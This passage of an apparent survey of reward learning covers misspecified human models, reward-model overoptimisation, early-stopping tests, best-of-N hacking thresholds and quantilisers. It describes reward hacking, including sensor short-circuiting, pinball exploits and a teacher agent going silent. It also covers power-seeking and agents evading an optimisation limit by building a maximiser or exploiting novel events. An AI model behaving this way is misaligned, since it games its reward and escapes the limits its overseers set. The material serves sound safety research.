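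Their optimistic result assumes that choices respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

where c measures how sharply each choice distinguishes between similar reward functions, and KL divergence measures the error in the human model. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error. Small modelling errors also did little harm in their experiments, which included a spacecraft-landing game with demonstrations from real people. Some simple navigation problems break the assumption, however.

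Even the optimistic result concerns the reward function, not regret. Hong and colleagues explain that they can't put a bound on the loss in performance without knowing where the agent will act, because some environments magnify small differences between the learned and true rewards. Their theorem supports further work on models of human behaviour, but a developer could not use it alone to certify that an agent has learned enough. Hong and colleagues also assume that enough data would identify the true reward function, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

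### Better priors and richer feedback

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a sensible decision. An agent could start with those assumptions too, although it could not have learned them from behaviour alone. But such judgements vary between cultures, and even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

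A sensible prior removes most of the ambiguity but can still limit how certain the agent can become. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the owner's answers are usually right and leaves a 1% chance that they are usually wrong, which could happen if the owner misunderstood the question in the same way each time. However many answers favour selling, they can multiply the odds on hypothesis 1 by at most 99, so its probability can never exceed 99.9%.

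That is more than enough for the original example, where selling would then be worth about 9.9. If selling against the owner's wishes were worth −9,000 instead of −90, the expected value of selling would stay just below zero, and no number of such answers could make selling better than renting. The agent would need a different kind of evidence, such as an explanation in the owner's own words or a conversation with the owner's family.

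Watching an expert act in many environments can narrow down the bonuses that Φ leaves open, because they stop cancelling out when the environment changes. To separate preferences from biases that the expert has in every environment, the agent also needs information about the biases themselves. In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, an agent that knew a person's bias often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. For example, a short-sighted driver's foolish attempt to overtake can reveal that they like speed, whereas a rational driver would merge in the same way whether or not they liked speed. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming random errors.

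Researchers can also try to get people to express preferences the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments on this, including training people. This might reduce misspecification when people answer questions, but it can't help an agent that learns from the behaviour of untrained people.

None of these methods is likely to produce a perfect model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect some ambiguity and misspecification to remain except perhaps in very narrow domains. They add that these problems matter less when the aim is to imitate a person, since an agent can copy behaviour well without the right explanation for it. The problems matter a great deal when the agent is meant to find plans the person would never have thought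 of.

An agent can also plan without resolving the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward function that fits the feedback and choose what performs best in the worst case, much as the minimax regret rule does. If the owner's answers could never distinguish between the two hypotheses, an agent using this approach would rent out the house. Like minimax regret, the approach can fail if a wrong assumption about the feedback removes the true reward function from the set.

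## Stopping the optimisation early

An agent with an imperfect model of people's preferences may still do more good than harm if it optimises that model only partway. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Other researchers have measured where the benefit ends and derived tests for stopping near that point.

### The rise and fall of true reward

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against each one by best-of-N sampling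 or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N sampling: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

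Here α and β depend on the reward model, and the original policy scores 0. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly with N. If the true reward peaked at 19 samples, it would not return to zero until about 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using tests with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

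Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on true reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A KL divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another, because reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-N sampling.

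A developer could stop at the peak of such a curve, but would have to measure the true reward at several points to find it.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall geometrically and derives a stopping test that needs only a limit on how wrong the proxy is. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Each corner represents a policy that never chooses at random.

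A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action. Each reward function corresponds to a direction through the polytope, and policies further in that direction earn more reward. To compare two reward functions, Karwowski and colleagues first remove the parts that don't affect how policies compare, including the bonuses Φ that leave the best policy unchanged. They then measure the angle between the two directions. If the angle is zero, both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

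Suppose that each month the agent managing the house can let it to tourists, let it to a local family or leave it empty. The shares of time spent on each add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle. The proxy rewards for a month of each are 1, 0.6 and 0, mostly because tourists pay more. The owner would like a family to live there, so the true rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0. The angle between these two reward functions is about 29°.

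| Stage | Tourists | Family | Empty | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| No empty months left | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Fully optimised | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The agent starts with an equal mix and always changes its policy in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. At first it mainly replaces empty months with tourists, which also raises the true reward. Once there are no empty months, it has reached an edge of the triangle and can raise the proxy only by replacing the family with tourists, which lowers the true reward.

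In larger problems, the path hits one boundary after another and turns further from the proxy's direction each time, so the risk of a fall grows as optimisation continues.

### The stopping test

Karwowski and colleagues proved that an agent can avoid the fall if it knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It should stop before the first change of policy for which

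(gain in proxy reward) / (distance between the two policies) < sin(θ) × |proxy|

The left side is the slope of the change. On the right, |proxy| is the steepest possible slope, which the agent gets by moving straight in the proxy's direction. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the corollary it implements has it right.)

The sine comes from a worst case. If a change makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, its slope is |proxy| × cos φ. The true reward may point up to θ away from the proxy, so its angle to the change could be as large as φ + θ. The change is sure to raise the true reward if φ + θ < 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ > sin θ.

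With θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so the agent stops when the slope drops below half of its maximum. In the letting example, the slope is 0.71 while the agent is filling empty months, then falls to 0.28 along the edge, 40% of the maximum. So the agent stops when no empty months are left, at a true reward of 0.94.

Up to that point, the reward has not fallen under any reward function within θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues also conclude that the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path, as long as the slope never increases. The slope never increases if the agent always follows the steepest route, and they expect this condition to hold roughly for most training methods. If the slope does increase, the agent still avoids the fall but may stop at a worse point than necessary.

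### What early stopping costs

The test makes the agent stop as soon as any reward function within the bound could fall, even if the true one would have kept rising. If the proxy in the letting example were exactly right, the agent would stop at a true reward of 0.85 when it could have reached 1.

Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs, branching trees and randomly connected situations. They drew the true rewards at random and paired them with proxies at various angles, across 30,400 runs. Without early stopping, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the runs. Early stopping prevented all of these falls, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment.

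These averages include the many runs with no fall to prevent. In the randomly connected environments, the average loss was about 10%, but half of the runs lost almost nothing and a few lost nearly everything. Even among runs with a fall, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early raised the final reward, on average, only if the fall was more than about a fifth of the full range of true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

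They also give a formula for the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not just those on one path. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a related method that trains a policy against every reward function sufficiently correlated with the true one.

### Finding a bound on the angle

In the experiments, the researchers knew the true reward and could calculate the angle exactly. An agent would have to estimate it, and an underestimate can invalidate the guarantee. With a bound of 20° in the letting example, the threshold would be 34% of the maximum slope. The slope along the edge is 40%, so the agent would keep optimising until it let the house only to tourists. Overestimating the angle is safer but makes the agent stop sooner. A bound of 80° puts the threshold at 98% of the maximum slope.

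Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. A reward model can be accurate on past data and still have a large angle. The model that overrated demolishing a house had a tiny average error, but its rewards are at an angle of 99° to the true ones, because the angle weights rare and common actions equally. From an equal mix of repairing, repainting and demolishing, optimising that model lowers the true reward from the first step, so no later stopping point would help.

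An agent with a posterior over reward functions could sample from it, measure the angle between the proxy and each sample, and use one of the largest angles as its bound. Trinh and colleagues bound regret in a similar way, and both methods would fail in the same way if the posterior were wrong.

### Using the test to decide when to ask again

The agent doesn't have to stop for good when the slope gets too low. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe how it could use the test to decide when it needs to know more about the true reward:

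1. The agent optimises its current proxy for as long as the slope stays above the threshold.
2. When the slope falls below the threshold, the agent asks for more information, which gives it a better proxy and a smaller bound on the angle.
3. It continues from its current policy with the new proxy, and repeats the process until no change would raise the proxy any further.

The agent therefore starts to act while it still knows little, and asks only when it knows too little to rule out that its next change would be harmful. In the letting example, it can fill the empty months without asking anything, because doing so is an improvement under every reward function within 30° of the proxy. It then has to find out whether the owner would rather let to tourists or to a family.

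Karwowski and colleagues prove that this process reaches the best policy for the true reward after a finite number of requests. They assume that every reply comes with a valid bound and that the bounds shrink towards zero. People's answers may not allow this, since some preferences remain ambiguous however much data the agent has. Karwowski and colleagues did not test the process experimentally.

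The process also doesn't account for the burden of asking questions. If the agent learned the owner's true values in the letting example, it would need a bound of about 5° before it could replace the tourists with the family, because the owner only slightly prefers the family. This precision would raise the true reward from 0.94 to 1. An agent that weighed the value of information against the burden of getting it might decide that the improvement wasn't worth the extra questions.

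Developers face a similar choice when they train language models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far a policy should move from its starting point, given the number of human comparisons used to train its reward model. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that more comparisons allow more optimisation, but do not give a formula for the limit.

### The hacking threshold

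The angle test requires each policy's visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large problems. Best-of-N sampling is easier to control because the developer only has to choose N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which more optimisation lowers the true reward even though the proxy score keeps rising.

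To find it, they replace each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest-scoring answers to 1 for the highest. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u. The expected true reward of the best of N samples is then

V(N) = ∫ r(u) × N u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

As N grows, the factor N u^(N−1) puts more and more weight on the highest percentiles. The hacking threshold is where the slope of V is zero:

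∫ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

In an invented example from the paper, the true reward r(u) of an answer at score quantile u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. The best answers are around the 92nd percentile, and the highest-scoring answers are worthless. A single random answer has an expected true reward of 0.19. The expected reward rises to 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples, then falls to 0.32 with 80 and 0.03 with 1,000. With more than 156 samples, the chosen answer is worse on average than a random one.

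Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the equation numerically. It needs both proxy and true scores for a set of sample answers, which the developer collects once before deployment. They suggest getting the true scores from another language model acting as judge, or from a reward model that is better but too slow for everyday use. If the judge or reward model systematically misjudges some answers, the threshold will be wrong too.

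HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N sampling, which picks one of N answers at random, each with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its score). A small λ makes the choice almost random, and a very large λ makes it almost always the highest-scoring answer. The developer can therefore generate many answers and still limit the optimisation by lowering λ.

In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best λ gave an expected reward about 10% higher than always picking the top-scoring summary. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Where the true reward rose and then fell as N increased, tuning N found the peak, and soft selection with a tuned λ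 reached it and then stayed almost level. Some reward models were so poor that picking a single answer at random worked best.

### More than one peak

HedgeTune searches for a single turning point because Khalaf and colleagues conclude that the true reward can change direction at most once as N grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the weaker result in *Whether or Where?* that V(N) cannot have more turning points than r(u). If r(u) rises once and then falls, V(N) has at most one peak, and the developer can safely stop at the first N where another sample brings no gain.

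Without that condition, stopping at the first peak can be a mistake. Suppose r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, so that answers scoring just below the top are poor but the highest-scoring ones are excellent. The expected true reward rises to 0.55 with 4 samples, falls to 0.45 with 25 and climbs to 0.92 with 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues saw a similar late recovery in some of their own experiments and called it "reward grokking".

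A developer can't be sure what will happen with more answers than were tested. A flaw that affects only the top thousandth of answers has little influence on the result until the number of answers approaches 1,000. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve.

They also show that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If its errors follow a normal distribution and are independent of the true reward, more samples never reduce the expected true reward. If very large errors are common enough, an extremely high proxy score is almost no evidence of a high true reward, and the expected true reward drops back to that of a random answer. It can fall even lower if the proxy makes its largest errors on bad answers.

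Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question, to see how common such failures are. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth by score were at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best when choosing between two answers. When choosing among 32, it was correct 5.9 percentage points less often.

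They then used half of the data to set a limit on N and the other half to test it. In the six problem cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 samples. Over all 65 cases, the gain was less than one percentage point. Soft selection did about as well as the limit.

### More search with an unreliable safety check

The effect also occurs in simulated robots. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot generate up to 75 possible movements at a time and carry out the one that a simulator scored highest for safety and progress. They deliberately introduced errors into the simulator. Across 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, but the share reached 49.8% with an accurate simulator.

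Using more candidates made results worse in some tasks. In the hardest group of tasks near simulated people, with a simulator that exaggerated the arm's response to commands, the safe completion rate fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. The researchers picked out this group because it showed the effect strongly.

Filtering out movements that the simulator predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem. With noise added to the predicted positions of objects, the number of unsafe movements that got through the filter rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The wider search found more movements that were dangerous in ways the simulator missed. Soft selection raised the rate of safe completion by about four percentage points when the errors were in the simulated arm's movement, but by only about one point when they were in the positions of objects.

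### Selection rules that don't need an exact stopping point

Some newer methods make the choice of N less critical. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a version of best-of-N that discourages answers the original model was unlikely to give, and its performance does not decline as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) presents a method that treats unusual answers pessimistically. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method's accuracy kept improving with more samples, while ordinary best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell.

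*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts the selection for each prompt using the pattern of the highest proxy scores, so it needs no true scores. Gui and colleagues did not test this method, but found that a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, was no better than chance at predicting where a limit on N would help. The same pattern of scores can occur whether the top answers are good or bad.

### Stopping a training run

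*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the true reward may already be falling by the time the proxy reward levels off during training. It recommends basing the decision to stop on separate evidence that the optimisation process can't influence.

*EvalStop* (2026) applies this idea on platforms that train many models at once, stopping a run when its scores on separate tests show that the model is getting worse at its task. In simulations that mixed healthy and failing runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were failing ones, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. It did much better than two simpler rules, which stopped every run after a fixed share of its training or stopped a run when its training loss levelled off. EvalStop has not yet been tried on real training runs, where the separate tests might not cover something that people care about.

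## Quantilisation: limiting how hard the agent optimises

Early stopping works only if someone can estimate when the true reward will start to fall. A quantiliser doesn't need that estimate, because it limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under ordinary behaviour. An action that was rare therefore stays fairly rare, even if the proxy wildly overrates it.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in a 2016 workshop paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, a trusted set of probabilities over actions, such as how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent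 gets closer to always picking the action with the highest proxy score. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

### A thousand ordinary actions

Suppose the agent managing the house has a list of 1,000 things that property managers have done with empty houses, all equally likely. Its proxy is the income for the year. One manager insured a house for far more than it was worth and burned it down, which brought in more money than anything else on the list.

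An agent that maximises the proxy burns the house down every time. Ordinary managers burn it down one time in 1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-earning actions, so it burns the house down one time in 100. This multiplies the ordinary managers' risk by 10, which is 1/q.

The same limit holds for any hidden cost. Let P(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The quantiliser discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by a factor of 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. If c(a) is a cost that the proxy leaves out, and it is never negative, then

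Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of ordinary behaviour. The agent doesn't have to know what the cost is or which actions incur it.

The table assumes that proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that the fire has a hidden cost of 1,000.

| Fraction kept, q | Chance of a fire | Average proxy score | Average hidden cost | Average true utility |
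|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 (maximisation) | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 raises the proxy score by 45 points and the cost by 9. Reducing it further to 0.01 raises the proxy score by only 4.5 points and the cost by another 90.

A quantiliser can also succeed where a KL penalty fails. In the earlier example, once the reward model overrated demolition strongly enough, the agent demolished the house 91% of the time despite the penalty. Demolition made up 0.1% of the data, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would choose it 1% of the time, however badly the model overrated it.

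### Why the guarantee is the best available

Taylor showed that a quantiliser gets the highest proxy score of any rule with the same limit on hidden costs, if the designer knows only that ordinary behaviour has a small average cost. A rule that makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was can't guarantee that limit, because the whole cost might fall on that action. For example, an agent that always took the second-best action on the list would avoid the fire, but it would make that action 1,000 times as likely, and that action might be the disastrous one. Any rule that keeps the guarantee must therefore apply the 1/q cap to every action. The rule scores highest under this cap when it starts with the top-ranked action and makes each one as likely as the cap allows.

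Best-of-N sampling with N = 10 picks the best of 10 random actions, which also makes no action more than 10 times as likely as before. In the example, its average proxy score is about 91, compared with 95 for the quantiliser, and the chance of a fire is practically the same.

The guarantee depends on which way the proxy can be wrong. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proved that quantilising gives the best worst case if the proxy may overrate actions by any amount but underrate them only by a limited amount. If only overrating is limited, either plain imitation or full maximisation has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

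Hidden benefits can mask hidden costs. Suppose another action on the list has a hidden benefit of 1,000 but a low proxy score. Ordinary behaviour then has an average hidden cost of zero, because the benefit cancels the fire. The quantiliser keeps the fire and discards the benefit, so it loses 10 on average. MIRI therefore lists ordinary actions with very high or very low value among the situations where quantilisers do badly.

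### Letting q shrink as the agent learns

A designer could use q as a graded stopping rule. The agent would start by mostly imitating people and would optimise harder as it learned more about their preferences. Let k be the average amount by which the proxy overrates ordinary actions. If the proxy never underrates them, then

true utility ≥ (average proxy score of the top fraction q) − k/q

and the agent can choose the q that makes the right side as large as possible. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best q is √(k/50).

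| Average overestimate, k | Best q | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 55 |
| 1 | 14% | 86 |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 96 |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 99 |

The agent is never allowed to optimise without limit, because q stays above zero as long as k does. But it can reach a point where more questions aren't worth asking. Reducing k from 1 to 0.1 raises the guarantee by about 10, but reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 3.

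This partly answers the problem that Fluri and colleagues raised. A low average error on past decisions limits what a quantiliser can lose, even though it doesn't make a reward model safe to maximise. The developer still has to establish k, and a sample of past decisions can easily miss a rare action. If that action could be arbitrarily bad, no sample would bound the average cost, so the developer also needs a limit on how bad any single action can be.

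Most published versions leave the designer to choose q or a similar parameter. Carey compared several fixed values. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) derive a reward threshold from the share of situations in which the reward might be wrong. They list a threshold that adapts as the agent learns among their open questions.

The fullest proposal for tying q to knowledge is Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), which notes that Taylor had already shown how to derive q from a limit on the proxy's average error. Gillen's agent has a probability distribution over the true utility of each policy. The developer measures how well this distribution predicts the true utility of ordinary policies, for example on held-out data, and calculates an upper limit on its average error. Quantilising can multiply this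 error by at most 1/q (after adding a constant so that the error is never negative). The agent then considers every utility function that fits within the resulting limit and picks the mix of policies with the best worst case, so a better measurement allows it to optimise harder.

The result is often exactly a quantiliser, but sometimes the agent also discards the highest-scoring policies because its estimates of them are too uncertain. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, this can be the best choice if the proxy gets worse quickly enough towards the top. In the house example, discarding the top action would have prevented the fire, but an agent would do so only if it knew its estimate for that action was unreliable.

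Gillen tried the method on toy problems with an invented error limit that was more than ten times the actual error. Real limits can also be loose. For a program that recognises handwritten digits, Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16%, when the true error was about 1.8%. In the example above, an agent that overestimated k ninefold would keep three times as many actions as it needed to.

Gillen's agent also doesn't update its beliefs about utility once it is in use. To turn the proposal into a stopping rule for elicitation, a developer would have to let the agent ask a question, recalculate its error limit and then lower q. None of these proposals includes that step.

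### Tests on faulty rewards

Everitt and colleagues study agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If any reward could be wrong in any way, no agent can reliably do well. But suppose that only a small share of situations is corrupt, that good situations are plentiful, and that the agent can stay wherever it likes. An agent that picks at random among all situations with a high enough observed reward then has an average regret of at most

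1 − (1 − √(share of corrupt situations))²

on a scale from 0 to 1. If 0.1% of situations are corrupt, the regret is at most 0.06. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can have a regret close to 1. So can a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for the corruption, since it still settles on one kind of situation, which might be the corrupt one.

They tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0. One, two or four good squares were worth 0.9, and the others 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

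| Good squares | Standard learner | Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The standard learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantiliser usually did much better, but its results varied widely because it sometimes settled on the corrupt square too. For one corrupt square in 25, the theory gives a threshold of 0.8 and guarantees a true reward of at least 0.64. This guarantee requires at least five squares worth 0.8 or more, and none of the grids had that many. With a single good square, the quantiliser got only 0.05 at that threshold.

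In more realistic problems, an agent can't stay in one place and keep collecting reward. The researchers' version for these problems has to estimate the value of every policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

Carey ran a more demanding test, using recordings of people playing three simple video games. The proxy in each game was only loosely related to what the designer wanted:

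- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to keep moving forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The maximiser leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and kept scoring.

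The quantilisers learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy scores. They achieved a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three games. In Hopper, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did much better than an agent that imitated all the recordings. In the other two games, imitating all the recordings did somewhat better than quantilising.

Video Pinball was the only game in which the guarantee applied, so the theory doesn't explain this pattern. Carey points out that the agents only approximate the behaviour they imitate. A small q also leaves the agents less data to learn from, since a quarter of the 380 pinball recordings is only 95. The experiments support quantilising over maximising a poor proxy, but give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

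### When the base distribution is a guess

In most applications, the base distribution would be a learned model of what people do. The guarantee then limits how far the agent can depart from that model, but the model may not match people's actual behaviour closely enough.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for agents with a KL penalty. A careful model of a person has to allow for things the person would never do, because it has too little data to rule them out. Suppose someone would never burn down a house, but the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could then do it 1% of the time.

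Unfamiliar situations make this worse. One hypothesis is that a person acts normally until some new kind of event happens, then maximises the proxy. No past data count against this hypothesis, because the event has never happened. An ideal Bayesian imitator, which favours hypotheses with short descriptions, must give it at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability of the ordinary hypothesis, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the event and the maximising behaviour. If both are simple, Δ is small, so an agent could wait for the event and then switch to near-maximal optimisation while staying within a modest KL limit.

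Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extremely slowly, so new and simple situations keep arising and more data barely help.

They tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited the KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. A limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something the original model would do only about once in 22,000 conversations.

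With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent much of the time. Another language model preferred the original teacher's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 85%.

The agent used most of its KL allowance at the start to switch to silence, and staying silent used little more. A developer who limited only the average divergence per word could therefore miss the problem in long conversations. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that has some probability under its base model. The theory also depends on near-maximal behaviour usually being simple, which the experiment does not show.

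Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and asks a mentor for help the rest of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than the person is, so a quantiliser based on it would keep its original guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator, or approximate it well, for a system as large as a language model.

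### Many decisions, and combinations of them

The risk adds up over many choices. With q = 0.1 and a 1% chance of disaster each day, the agent has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster in 100 days. Ordinary behaviour, at 0.1% a day, would have about a 10% chance.

Quantilising each step separately is riskier when harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose one manager in ten borrows against the house, one in ten puts the money into a friend's business, and one in ten cancels the insurance. Each choice raises the expected income and is fairly harmless alone, but together they could ruin the owner. If managers make these choices independently, only one in 1,000 makes all three. A quantiliser that keeps the top 10% at each step could make all three every time, which multiplies the risk by 1,000 instead of 10.

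The agent can avoid this by quantilising whole plans. The ruinous plan has a base probability of one in 1,000, so with q = 0.1 the agent would choose it at most 1% of the time. Gillen suggests building the plan one action at a time, with the probabilities for each action depending on the actions already chosen, so that each plan is as likely as if the agent had drawn it whole.

This protection makes the agent's optimisation much weaker. In a plan of 100 independent decisions, each with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, keeping the top 10% at every step raises the average score per decision by 45 points, while keeping the top 10% of whole plans raises it by only about 5.

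### Hard tasks and unsafe habits

A quantiliser can multiply the risk people already take. If property managers do something ruinous once in 10,000 times, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 could do it up to one time in ten. Making the base distribution safer, for example by including only the actions of careful managers, lowers this limit in proportion but may also remove some of the best actions.

A hard task may require a very small q. If only one ordinary attempt in a million succeeds, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and the guarantee then only limits hidden harm to a million times its ordinary level. With 1,000 equally likely actions, an agent with a q of 0.001 or less always picks the highest-rated action, as a maximiser would. As a rough intuition, Gillen compares a quantiliser with q = 0.001, based on human behaviour, to a person of one-in-1,000 ability.

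Under Gillen's proposal, the reliability of the proxy determines q, so the agent would attempt such a task less effectively instead of taking the extra risk. A commenter pointed out that, in practice, people would always be tempted to allow a little more optimisation. Gillen agreed, but hoped that a calculated limit would be less tempting to change than one the designer had picked by hand.

In 2025, Google DeepMind judged that limiting optimisation was unlikely to be cost-effective. That is plausible for tasks such as making a scientific discovery, where the valuable actions are ones almost nobody takes. Limiting optimisation may lose little in managing a house, where many ordinary plans are nearly as good as the best one. In the first example, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 gave up only 5% of the highest proxy score.

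### Whether quantilisers seek power

Many researchers worry that an agent with almost any goal would try to stay in operation and gain resources, since both are useful for most goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that agents that aren't maximisers can also have this tendency. Roughly, they call a decision rule retargetable if changing its goal can switch its choice from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. They prove that such a rule chooses from the larger set under most versions of its goal. Staying in operation and keeping options open usually lead to the larger set.

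They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the character can die now or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. If all three outcomes are equally likely under the base distribution and q is 0.5, a quantiliser picks its top-ranked outcome two thirds of the time and its second-ranked outcome one third of the time. The character is therefore more likely to survive than die under four of the six rankings, all except the two that put death first. The result extends to this quantiliser.

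A different base distribution can prevent this. If it gave death a probability of 98% and the other outcomes 1% each, the quantiliser would survive at most 4% of the time, whatever its goal. Similarly, an agent would rarely take control of other people's property if its base distribution almost never included doing so. But people often seek money and influence by ordinary means, so the cap does much less to stop an agent from doing the same.

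An agent could also evade its own limit by building a maximiser to do the work. MIRI argues that a quantiliser would avoid this if people rarely build maximisers. Gillen is less sure and suggests a penalty for gaining more power than the quantiliser should need.

### Aiming for an acceptable result

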